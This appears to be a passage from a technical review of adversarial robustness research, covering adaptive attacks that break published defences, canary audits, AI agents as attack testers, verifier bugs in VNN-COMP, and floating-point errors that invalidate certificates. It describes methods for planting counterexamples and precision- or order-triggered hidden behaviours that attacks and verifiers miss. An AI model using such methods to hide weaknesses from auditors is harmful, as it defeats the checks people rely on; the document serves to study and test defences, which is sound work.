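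Mujkanovic and colleagues designed an attack for each defence and scored robustness over a range of attack sizes. The scores fell by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN when the attacker targeted the whole test set. The team had adjusted the defences' settings to make them more robust, so poorly chosen settings don't explain the result.

Some of the attacks were very simple. One defence deletes links between items with dissimilar features, because earlier attacks tended to add such links. An attacker can evade this just by adding links between similar items, and a first working version took about half an hour to build.

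Another defence, SVD-GCN, took three days to break. It replaces the table of links with a simplified version that keeps only the strongest patterns, and the gradients of this simplification are very unstable. The attackers got a usable gradient by computing the simplification once, for the original links, and estimating how much of each new link would survive it. Changing 5% of the links then reduced accuracy to 9% on one standard citation dataset. On the score for the whole range of attack sizes, where 1 is perfect, the defence got about 0.02 against this attack and 0.25 or higher against attacks borrowed from the other models.

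A third defence, ProGNN, looked robust against links altered before training unless the attacker knew the random numbers used in training. The team overcame this by training several copies with different random numbers and attacking a randomly chosen copy at each step.

Together, the two reviews found that the robustness reported for 14 of 16 defences was seriously overstated. In AutoAttack's first large test, only 13 of 49 models lost more than ten percentage points of robust accuracy, but many of the 49 had been trained with variants of adversarial training. The two reviews are therefore the better guide to a new kind of defence that only its developers have tested.

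Faulty code can mislead even expert reviewers. Sabre, a defence that filters an image's frequencies and then reconstructs it, appeared in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main conferences in computer security. In *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2024) found signs of gradient masking in the published results and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. The developers responded with a modified defence that had another bug, and correcting one line of its code reduced robust accuracy to below the baseline.

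The results showed signs of masking before anyone found the bug, which supports the view that careful readers can catch such errors. But the reviewers missed the signs, even though the Athalye review had made them well known six years earlier.

Researchers in a neighbouring field have made the same mistake. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct people's faces from a network trained on their photographs, and developers judge privacy defences by how often the attack fails. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed only the attack's loss and its learning rate, which they raised tenfold. On one face dataset, the attack then recovered 1.16 to 6.59 times as many recognisable faces. For the defence with the largest increase, the share rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

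### Planting weak points during training

A tester who doesn't know where a model's weak points are can create some and see how they behave. Jung and Szyller do this with "canaries", training images that they deliberately mislabel.

1. They train a reference model and use it to find training images close to a change of class. The score is m − ε‖∇m‖₁, where m is the correct class's lead over the runner-up. It estimates the smallest lead that an attacker could leave within an ℓ∞ distance of ε.
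2. They take the 1% of training images with the lowest scores, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10, and replace each label with the runner-up class. A picture of a cat might now have the label "dog".
3. They train the defended model on the altered data and keep the canaries for which it has learned the wrong label.
4. They attack each of these with 20 steps of PGD, trying to bring back the original answer, "cat", with a change of at most 8/255.

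With ordinary adversarial training, the model learned the wrong label for 337 of the 500 canaries, and the attack restored the right label for 307 of those 337 (91.1%). A comparable attack on correctly classified ordinary images succeeded 36.8% of the time. At 4/255, the attack had already recovered 61% of the canaries. Adding the canaries hardly changed the model's robust accuracy on the normal test set, so they had not simply ruined the model.

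The audit also showed differences between defences that had scored about the same on ordinary tests. The ordinary success rate was between 35% and 39% for all three types of adversarial training that Jung and Szyller tested. On the canaries, it was 91% for the standard method, 89% for MART and 64% for the TRADES variant.

The 91.1% is the attack's success rate on canaries, which are not natural inputs. It therefore does not show how often the attack succeeds on the worst natural inputs, which ordinary averages hide. The model was trained to label one picture of a cat "dog", while thousands of correctly labelled pictures taught it to label similar ones "cat". The wrong answer probably covers only a small area around the canary, and the attack only has to move the picture out of that area. This turns a wrong answer into a right one, which is the opposite of what a real attacker wants.

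One of Jung and Szyller's comparisons suggests how much the mislabelling contributes. In their TRADES experiments, they also mislabelled images chosen at random. The attack recovered 52% to 54% of the random images whose wrong label the model had learned, compared with 64% of the images chosen for being near a boundary and about 39% of ordinary images. More than half of the gap between near-boundary and ordinary images therefore appeared without any search for weak points. However, the model learned the wrong label for fewer than a quarter of the random images, so the ones it did learn may be unusual.

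The audit is therefore better for comparing defences under the same treatment than for estimating the risk for any real image. Jung and Szyller note that they make no claim about the average input.

They applied the same audit to two certified defences. The table gives mean certified radii, in ℓ2 for randomized smoothing and in ℓ∞ for CROWN-IBP, an interval-based training method.

| Defence | Ordinary images | Canaries | Canaries recovered | Recovered inside the certified radius |
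|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 0.449 | 0.061 | 26.9% | 0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.0459 | 0.0090 | 31.7% | 0% |

No recovery contradicted a certificate. The certified radii were small, as they should be where there is little robustness. About 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries got a radius of 0, which guarantees nothing.

The absence of violations shows only that the attack failed. Twenty steps of PGD found no violations inside the certified balls of the 234 smoothing canaries and 164 CROWN-IBP canaries that the model had learned. A certifier that was wrong on rare inputs, or by a tiny distance, would easily have passed this test.

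### AI agents as testers

Adaptive attacks need a person who understands the defence. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to test most image defences was for someone to write and run attack code specific to each one. Most developers can't spare such a person for three days. If AI agents could do this work, every new defence could be tested with an adaptive attack before publication.

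*AutoAdvExBench* measures how well agents can break defences. The agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each one. It succeeds if its altered images cut the model's accuracy to less than half of what it was. The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Its developers found 211 suitable papers with public code, but could not get most of the code to run after a few hours' work on each. Independent testers would face the same obstacle with those defences.

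In the final version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the best combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences but only 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model mentioned, broke 30% of the real ones.

An earlier version of the study measured how far agents got through four steps, in order: running the defended model, making it differentiable, carrying out a one-step attack and carrying out a full PGD attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first step for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Most of its failures came before any attack began. Agents struggled with messy code, and none broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. When a defence masked its gradients, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix on its own. In one case it made up a gradient that added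 up the pixels.

These scores date from the first half of 2025. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so the scores probably far understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. Newer results come from attacks on language models, which a later section covers. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrote attack algorithms until the algorithms outperformed more than thirty existing methods, and proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports an automated attack that did at least as well as four earlier adaptive attacks against all but one of the defences in its comparison.

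Agents have made adaptive attacks cheap to try. In the early version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a run cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, and the most expensive model, OpenAI's o1, was one of the least successful. An agent's successful attack is as good as a human expert's, because anyone can check the altered images.

An agent's failure to break a defence is stronger evidence of robustness if the agent usually breaks weak defences. Suppose half of all new defences are breakable and an agent breaks 37% of those. If it fails on a defence, the chance that the defence is breakable drops only from 50% to 39%. With an agent that breaks 90% of weak defences, the chance would drop to 9%. Testers could measure this rate on defences that people have already broken, but a defence that works in a new way, as the dummy classes did, may be harder for the agent than any of those.

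## Whether the verification tools are correct

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Verifiers are complicated, their developers keep extending them to new kinds of network, and they have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it, but a verifier that reports "proven" usually gives the user nothing to check.

### Why researchers use attacks to check proofs

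People normally discover that a "proven" result is false only by finding a counterexample. This works well on easy problems, because attacks or other verifiers soon contradict a wrong answer. On the hardest problems, one verifier may report a proof while the others run out of time and every attack fails. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoundnessBench* that nobody then knows the right answer. People believe the proof because a search for counterexamples failed, so the certificate has the same weakness as an attack test.

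This happened in the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The team behind the verifier α,β-CROWN contributed a benchmark of two small vision transformers, which are networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. To make the problems hard, the team left out every image that a simple verifier could certify. They also left out every image that PGD could break in 100 steps with 1,000 restarts, which removed most of the images that could have exposed a false proof.

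Marabou, a verifier from another team, reported every problem in the benchmark as proven, and no participant found a counterexample to contradict it. According to Zhou and colleagues, the claims later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

### Planting counterexamples that attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, also called SoundnessBench, from networks they knew had counterexamples. Zimmermann and colleagues had planted adversarial examples to test whether an attack could find them, but SoundnessBench needs counterexamples that attacks do not find. This is because most verifiers begin with a quick attack, and if it succeeds, the code that constructs proofs never runs.

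For each network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate 20 random inputs with random labels. The inputs are tiny, with 10 values or 5 × 5 pixels in one or three channels. Each has an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.2 or 0.5 around it, and the balls don't overlap.
2. In ten of the balls, choose a random point near a corner, where every value has moved by at least 98% of the permitted amount. Give this point the wrong label.
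3. Train the network on two objectives at once. One makes the wrong class win at the planted points, but aims for a lead of only 0.01, because a larger lead made the points easier for attacks to find. The other is adversarial training with PGD on all 20 inputs.
4. Attack the trained network with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each 5,000 steps long. Discard every planted counterexample that the attacks expose.

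The two objectives conflict, and correcting the network at one attacked point often broke it at another. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together. On four networks, this kept an average of 5.8 to 10 out of 10 counterexamples hidden, while training on only the latest attack hid none.

The final attacks missed 206 of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks. Each network also has ten inputs with no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that "violated" is always the right answer.

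The hidden counterexamples lie in very small regions. In one network with 25 input values, a counterexample was on average 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point, while the ball being checked had a radius of 0.5. If such a region is equally narrow in every direction, it fills about 10⁻⁸² of the ball, so random sampling would practically never hit it. Adversarial training has presumably also removed most of the gradients that would lead PGD there.

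This is a serious problem for attack tests, because five million PGD steps per input found none of these 206 counterexamples, even though the networks were tiny. Nothing in ordinary training favors such points, so the result doesn't imply that honest developers' models contain many of them. But a dishonest developer might be able to plant a weakness that an auditor's attacks would miss. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on networks of practical size.

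### False proofs and their causes

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per problem. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one that splits a hard problem into cases by the signs of neurons and one that splits it by ranges of input values. They also ran two versions of Marabou. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support the vision transformers, so the researchers ran them on only 186 of the 206 problems.

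| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 of 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 of 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 29 of 206 | Vision transformers, tanh |
| Marabou 2024 | 0 of 186 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | – |

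The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same cause. Both tools compute their bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which had a bug in how it handled average pooling. This operation slides a window across the image and replaces the values inside it with their average. The library's code treated the window as always moving by its own width, so that successive windows never overlap.

Suppose a layer has five values in a row, and a window averages three neighboring values at a time, moving one place at each step. The middle value then contributes to all three averages. Bounds that ignore the overlap can understate how far an attacker can push the output by changing that value. The library gave no warning when its assumption was wrong. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

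The bug also shows a weakness in the usual way of checking verifiers, which is to compare their answers. Two leading tools agreed on false proofs because they shared code. Agreement is much better evidence when the tools have separate code and, ideally, use different methods.

The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. Its developers suspect the way it interacts with part of Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

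The tools gave false proofs only for networks with less common components, not for the fully connected networks or the plain convolutional networks with ReLU. A proof therefore deserves more trust when the verifier's developers have heavily tested that type of network.

However, a verifier that always runs out of time never gives a false proof, so finding no false proofs can be weak evidence that a verifier is correct. α,β-CROWN gave none for vision transformers, but it also failed to prove any of the ordinary problems on those networks.

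Zhou and colleagues also inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, using four small convolutional networks to see how large a bug had to be before the benchmark caught it. When the bug made the verifier's bounds too narrow, the first false proof appeared only after the bounds had shrunk by 26% to 50%. When the bug made the verifier skip some of the new cases in each round, the first false proof appeared once it skipped 38% to 45% of them. A verifier that skipped a third of the new cases would therefore have passed the test on these networks.

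### How the competition decides who is right

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time, and −150 points for an incorrect answer. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer, so if tools disagree, the one that reports "violated" has to supply a counterexample. The organisers accept a "proven" result unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample.

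These rules can reward guessing. A tool that reports "proven" without a proof gains points on average if rivals refute fewer than one in 16 of those reports. SobolBox works roughly this way. It samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports "proven" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

In the 2025 competition, the organisers accepted 1,122 of SobolBox's "proven" answers, the third-highest number among seven tools, and counted 55 of its answers as incorrect. SobolBox earned 11,220 points for the accepted proofs and lost 8,250 for the errors, before the organisers rescaled the points for each benchmark.

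The count of errors also depended on how strictly the organisers checked counterexamples. Computers round numbers slightly differently, so some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues therefore scored the same answers twice in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), once accepting only exact violations and once also accepting near misses of up to one millionth.

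| Tool | Accepted proofs, exact | Accepted proofs, with tolerance | Errors, exact | Errors, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |

For SobolBox, 382 unchanged answers were reclassified from correct proofs to errors. The more lenient check isn't necessarily more accurate, because a tolerance changes what counts as a violation. Suppose a network outputs its input x, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and the property says that the output stays below 1.00005. The property is true, and a verifier can prove it. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, x = 1 counts as a violation, so a tool that reports "violated" is also correct.

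Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule for 2026 that treats such cases separately. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any "proven" result from another tool. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its 10 points, but the other tools lose no points.

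Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but a borderline counterexample can no longer cause a correct proof to be counted as an error. However, an incorrect proof also goes unpenalised if the only known counterexamples are borderline. The organisers' own run of the network involves rounding too, a problem the next section examines.

### The 2026 results

The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The last column counts both incorrect answers and cases where a tool reported "violated" without a valid counterexample.

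| Place | Tool | Problems solved | Incorrect, or no valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
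| 13 | Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate's 955 errors are probably not all false proofs. Agate is an early prototype, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it submitted. Results from a benchmark of sentence classifiers support this explanation. The best tools found counterexamples for 662 problems, while Agate received 661 penalties and no credit for any counterexample, as one would expect if it had correctly reported "violated" but submitted corrupted inputs.

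NeuralSAT made 94 errors, 86 in the same benchmark of sentence classifiers and eight in a new version of SoundnessBench. Ladner and colleagues don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, so it's unclear how many of the 94 were false proofs. α,β-CROWN's single error, also in SoundnessBench, could likewise be either kind.

The new version of SoundnessBench has two larger networks and 60 problems. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of these and Vibecheck for 39, while SuperSimple, which relies on PGD to find counterexamples, found none. Stronger tools can therefore find counterexamples that standard attacks miss. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed this benchmark, so α,β-CROWN's result is less independent than Vibecheck's.

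Another benchmark uses logical puzzles whose answers are known. Each puzzle has up to 100 variables and a list of conditions, and a solution sets every variable to "true" or "false" so that all the conditions hold. Edoardo Manino, who designed the benchmark, turned 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable puzzles into networks that have a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. All 14 of SuperSimple's errors and CORA's only error were in this benchmark. However, these networks are very different from image classifiers, so a tool that passes could still have a bug in average pooling, for example.

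AI wrote most of Vibecheck, the tool that came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN, and had no recorded errors. It did not report more proofs than α,β-CROWN in any of the 24 benchmarks, so its results contain no suspicious surplus of proofs like Marabou's in 2023.

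AI could make it much easier to write independent verifiers for cross-checking. Cross-checking helps less on the hardest problems. On 60 problems drawn from the certified image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen had trained, α,β-CROWN reported 27 proofs and Vibecheck reported 22, so Vibecheck did not confirm at least five of α,β-CROWN's proofs.

The 2023 vision-transformer benchmark produced another result that is hard to check. ACT, which came tenth overall, won the benchmark by reporting all 200 problems as proven. α,β-CROWN proved 123, and no tool found a counterexample. On a benchmark of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, ACT had proved only 35 problems and α,β-CROWN 127. Nobody has shown that any of ACT's vision-transformer proofs is false, and it may have a method that suits these networks. But according to its description, the vision-transformer benchmark may fail to reveal unsound verifiers,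 so the lack of a counterexample is only weak evidence that the proofs are correct.

### Proofs that a second program can check

Developers can test a verifier more thoroughly without waiting for a counterexample. ACT, for example, runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the network's intermediate values lie within the verifier's bounds. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug even if the verifier's final answer is right. But this check can miss errors that the samples don't trigger.

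A stronger remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program can check. Users then don't have to trust the verifier, because the checker will reject a faulty proof whatever bug produced it.

The small network used earlier to explain interval bounds shows how this works. Its output is y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the model's answer changes if y reaches 0.3. The written proof would use the two cases from branch and bound:

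1. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = x₁ − x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 0.6 and −x₂ ≤ −0.4 gives y ≤ 0.2, which contradicts y ≥ 0.3.
2. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then y = x₂ − x₁. Adding x₂ ≤ 0.6 and −x₁ ≤ −0.4 gives y ≤ 0.2, the same contradiction.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each inequality follows from the network or the permitted range, and that the sums are correct. It doesn't have to search for anything, so it can be a short program without the graphics-processor code and optimisation software where bugs in verifiers can go unnoticed.

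The same approach works for larger ReLU networks, where each fully split case is a list of linear inequalities. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if such a list has no solution, multiplying the inequalities by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them gives an obvious contradiction, such as 0.3 ≤ 0.2. The verifier only has to write down those numbers for each case.

The main drawback is the size of the proof. Twenty undecided neurons can produce about a million cases. If the network has 10,000 neurons and the proof stores one eight-byte number per neuron in each case, a million cases take up 80 gigabytes for a single image. Many proofs need far fewer cases, but the hardest problems, where an independent check would be most useful, also have the longest proofs.

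A checker can also accept false proofs if it translates the network into inequalities incorrectly. It would have accepted the false proofs that auto_LiRPA caused if it took the inequalities for average pooling from auto_LiRPA, but would have rejected those proofs if it worked out the inequalities itself. The part of the checker that translates each type of layer into inequalities therefore needs the most careful review.

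Research on such proofs dates back to at least 2022. Zhou and colleagues object that the early proof-producing verifiers are restricted to one underlying tool, so they can't check the answers of others. NeuralSAT's developers have since published their own work on generating and checking proofs. The competition's organisers named compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026 but don't require them yet. α,β-CROWN could therefore earn full points in 2026 for 1,982 "proven" answers without submitting any proofs.

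A developer could instead prove that the verifier's code is correct, as *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* does for one certifier. This is easier for a certifier with a short calculation than for a large branch-and-bound tool that changes every year. With a proof checker, developers can keep changing the verifier, because only the checker has to stay correct.

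## Whether a proof about real numbers holds for the program that runs

A verifier without bugs can still prove a theorem about something other than the program that runs. Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The program uses floating point, so it stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits and rounds the result of nearly every operation.

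A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) but not 2²⁴ + 1. A program that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right rounds the first sum back to 2²⁴ and gets 0. If it computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 instead, it gets 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 1. Developers often don't control the order, because graphics processors split long sums into parts and combine them in whatever order is fastest.

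Murray distinguishes two ways rounding can make a certificate false. The running network may compute slightly different scores from those in the proof, or the verifier may make its own rounding errors.

### The first false certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to refute certificates through rounding in the network's execution. They trained two small image classifiers, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and left them unchanged. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the question into an optimisation problem for the solver Gurobi. For 32 certified images from each dataset, the attack worked as follows:

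1. Dim the image until MIPVerify can only just certify it. The target was a brightness at which a further reduction of one ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the input in the ball where the original class has the smallest lead.
3. Change small patches of that input at random, by up to 0.0000002 per pixel at a time, and keep each change that reduces the lead. Stop if rounding errors tip the answer.

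Jia and Rinard ran each network with five common ways of computing convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found an input inside the certified ball that the running network classified differently. The certificates were the same for all five methods, but the choice of method affected how often they found such inputs. On CIFAR-10, they found them in 6 to 25 out of 32 cases, depending on the method. The highest number was for Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors.

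The dimmed images were as close as possible to the limit of what MIPVerify could prove, so the result is little evidence about images with a larger lead. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its looser bounds left enough slack to avoid the problem.

Jia and Rinard removed that slack by designing the network themselves. In exact arithmetic, the input to its last hidden neuron never rises above 0 but reaches 0 at the worst point in the ball. The network compares this neuron's output with a fixed score of 10⁻⁷. CROWN proved that the neuron stays off, so the fixed score is always higher. With all five convolution methods, rounding errors pushed the neuron's output above 10⁻⁷ and changed the network's answer.

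Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding errors in the solver instead. They built a network with a hidden behaviour meant to escape a complete verifier. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity later tried this attack on several verifiers in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) and got results for eight configurations. Three missed the hidden behaviour, and all three relied on an optimisation solver. The five that caught it computed bounds layer by layer without such a solver.

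Rounding can make the computed certified radius slightly too large, even for a linear classifier, where the formula is only one line. Jin and colleagues searched for adversarial examples in that small excess by moving the input towards the decision boundary by the computed radius and then trying many neighbouring floating-point values. They did not have to alter the model or choose special images.

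The attack succeeded on more than half of the inputs to random linear classifiers, up to 23% of inputs to a linear classifier on MNIST, and up to 15% of inputs to a neural network. For these rates, Jin and colleagues measured the size of each change with ordinary software, which also rounds its results. When they required the true size to be within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero.

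Many of these violations are tiny, and the change falls inside the radius only at the thirteenth decimal place. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the error depends on the model and the data. Jin and colleagues could still attack some models after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed radius never exceeds the true one.

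### Soundness in theory and in practice

Interval arithmetic accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors, but not necessarily the network's. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds hold for every result the deployed program can produce. Those results depend on the program's environment, which includes the hardware, the software library, the precision and the order of operations.

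Suppose a program using 32-bit floating-point arithmetic adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts 2²⁴. In that order, every step is exact and the result is 512. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic in the same order computes the interval [512, 512], which is correct for exact arithmetic. But if the hardware starts with 2²⁴, rounding removes each 1 as the program adds it, and the result is 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

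Szász and colleagues used sums like this to trigger hidden behaviour in an MNIST classifier. One network contained the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and changed its answers when the result was 0. It classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. A second network did the reverse. The environment alone triggers the change, so the attacker doesn't need to alter any image.

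The behavior of three other networks depended on the order of summation. With the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, one had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at once. The network whose trigger was hardest to detect contained the sum of 512 ones. It behaved normally in all eight environments tested, although other orders of summation would activate the trigger.

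Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the images. All ten configurations missed the precision trigger and the 512-ones trigger, and six also missed another order trigger. All ten caught the easiest trigger, because bounds computed in the usual order already included the harmful value.

Most of these certificates are true of the network in exact arithmetic, and the verifiers were given no information about where the network would run. The experiment therefore shows a limit on what such certificates cover that would remain even if the verifiers had no bugs.

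A verifier can avoid the problem by following the deployed program's exact order, precision and rounding rules. In the example, interval arithmetic that starts with 2²⁴ gives an interval from 0 to 1,024, which contains both possible results. This doesn't help if the order is unknown or changes from run to run. The verifier would then need to find the orders with the most extreme results, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. They proved that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find those orders.

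### A separate bound on rounding error

A verifier can avoid searching through the orders by bounding the largest error any of them could cause. Murray did this for Lipschitz certification, which accepts an answer if the winning class's margin exceeds L·ε.

Murray first checked whether a repair was needed, because Lipschitz bounds usually understate robustness and that slack might have absorbed the rounding errors. The tests used a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues that computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

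Murray found false certificates on three ordinarily trained 32-bit networks, but only at ℓ2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, those radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a PGD search over images with ordinary 8-bit pixels found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

The result changed when Murray chose some of the weights. In the MNIST network, Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and changed the output layer's biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic the network behaves almost as before, and biases do not affect the Lipschitz constant. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so adding a million to a hidden value of 0.40 gives 1,000,000.375. The output layer then sums many products of such large numbers, which introduces more rounding errors,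 before its bias removes the million.

The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and the search proved 24 of those certificates (0.25%) false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates (2.5% of those issued) on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. The true numbers may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

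A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and subtracts two further terms:

computed margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at any other input in the ball. The proof needs both because it goes from the computed margin to the exact margin at the original input, then to the exact margin at the altered input, and finally to the margin the program would compute there. In the earlier example with a margin of 3 and an L of 2, error terms of 0.1 each would lower the limit from 1.5 to 1.4.

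Murray computes these terms layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by up to roughly the most it can stretch any vector. It also adds new errors, which grow with the size of the values and the number of terms in each sum. A separate check ensures that no number becomes too large for the format.

The rounding error of a 32-bit sum of n terms is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. For the sum with 512 ones, this gives 514 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵, or about 1,028, which is well above the drop from 512 to 0. Such a bound therefore holds even when the order is unknown, provided the precision is known. Murray's machine-checked proof assumes one fixed order, although the formula it uses is valid for any order.

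The table shows how much the extra terms reduce the number of certified inputs. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, here in a version with 62 classes, and HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics. The last column is for a mode that also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measures how far the 32-bit results differ from the 64-bit ones.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ2) | Certified, rounding ignored | Certified, worst-case bound | Certified, with measurement |
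|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

CIFAR-10 loses far more than the others because it combines large inputs with a small ε. The rounding bound grows with the size of the whole input, while L·ε depends on the size of the permitted change. Network size does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses only 1.16 points.

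The new check also helps to interpret the search that found no false certificates at the standard radii, which by itself could not prove that none exist. On MNIST, the check proves that rounding cannot invalidate the original certificates, except for 0.09 of the 95.74 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, more than a quarter of the certificates remain unproven even with measurement, and the failed search is the only evidence for them.

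The check rejected every false certificate Murray found. It certified nothing for the networks with altered biases, and nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. ERAN, the only other public tool Murray knows of for networks of this size, accounts for rounding in the network, but its 32-bit mode certified correct answers for at most 0.02% of images on four of the five image models tested.

### Noise that carries a trace

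The proof behind randomized smoothing relies on the noisy copies of two nearby images overlapping, so that votes on one image carry information about the other. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) showed that floating-point addition can destroy this overlap.

When a program adds noise to a number a, rounding leaves a trace of a in the result. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that tests for this trace. It subtracts a from its input x, adds a back, and returns 1 if the result is exactly x. The result almost always equals x if x came from adding noise to a, but often differs if x came from adding noise to another number.

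They set a to 210/255, about 0.82, with σ = 0.5. Nearly all of the 100,000 noisy copies of a got the answer 1, so the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26. But only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 got that answer, so the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is 0.82 from a and therefore inside the certified radius.

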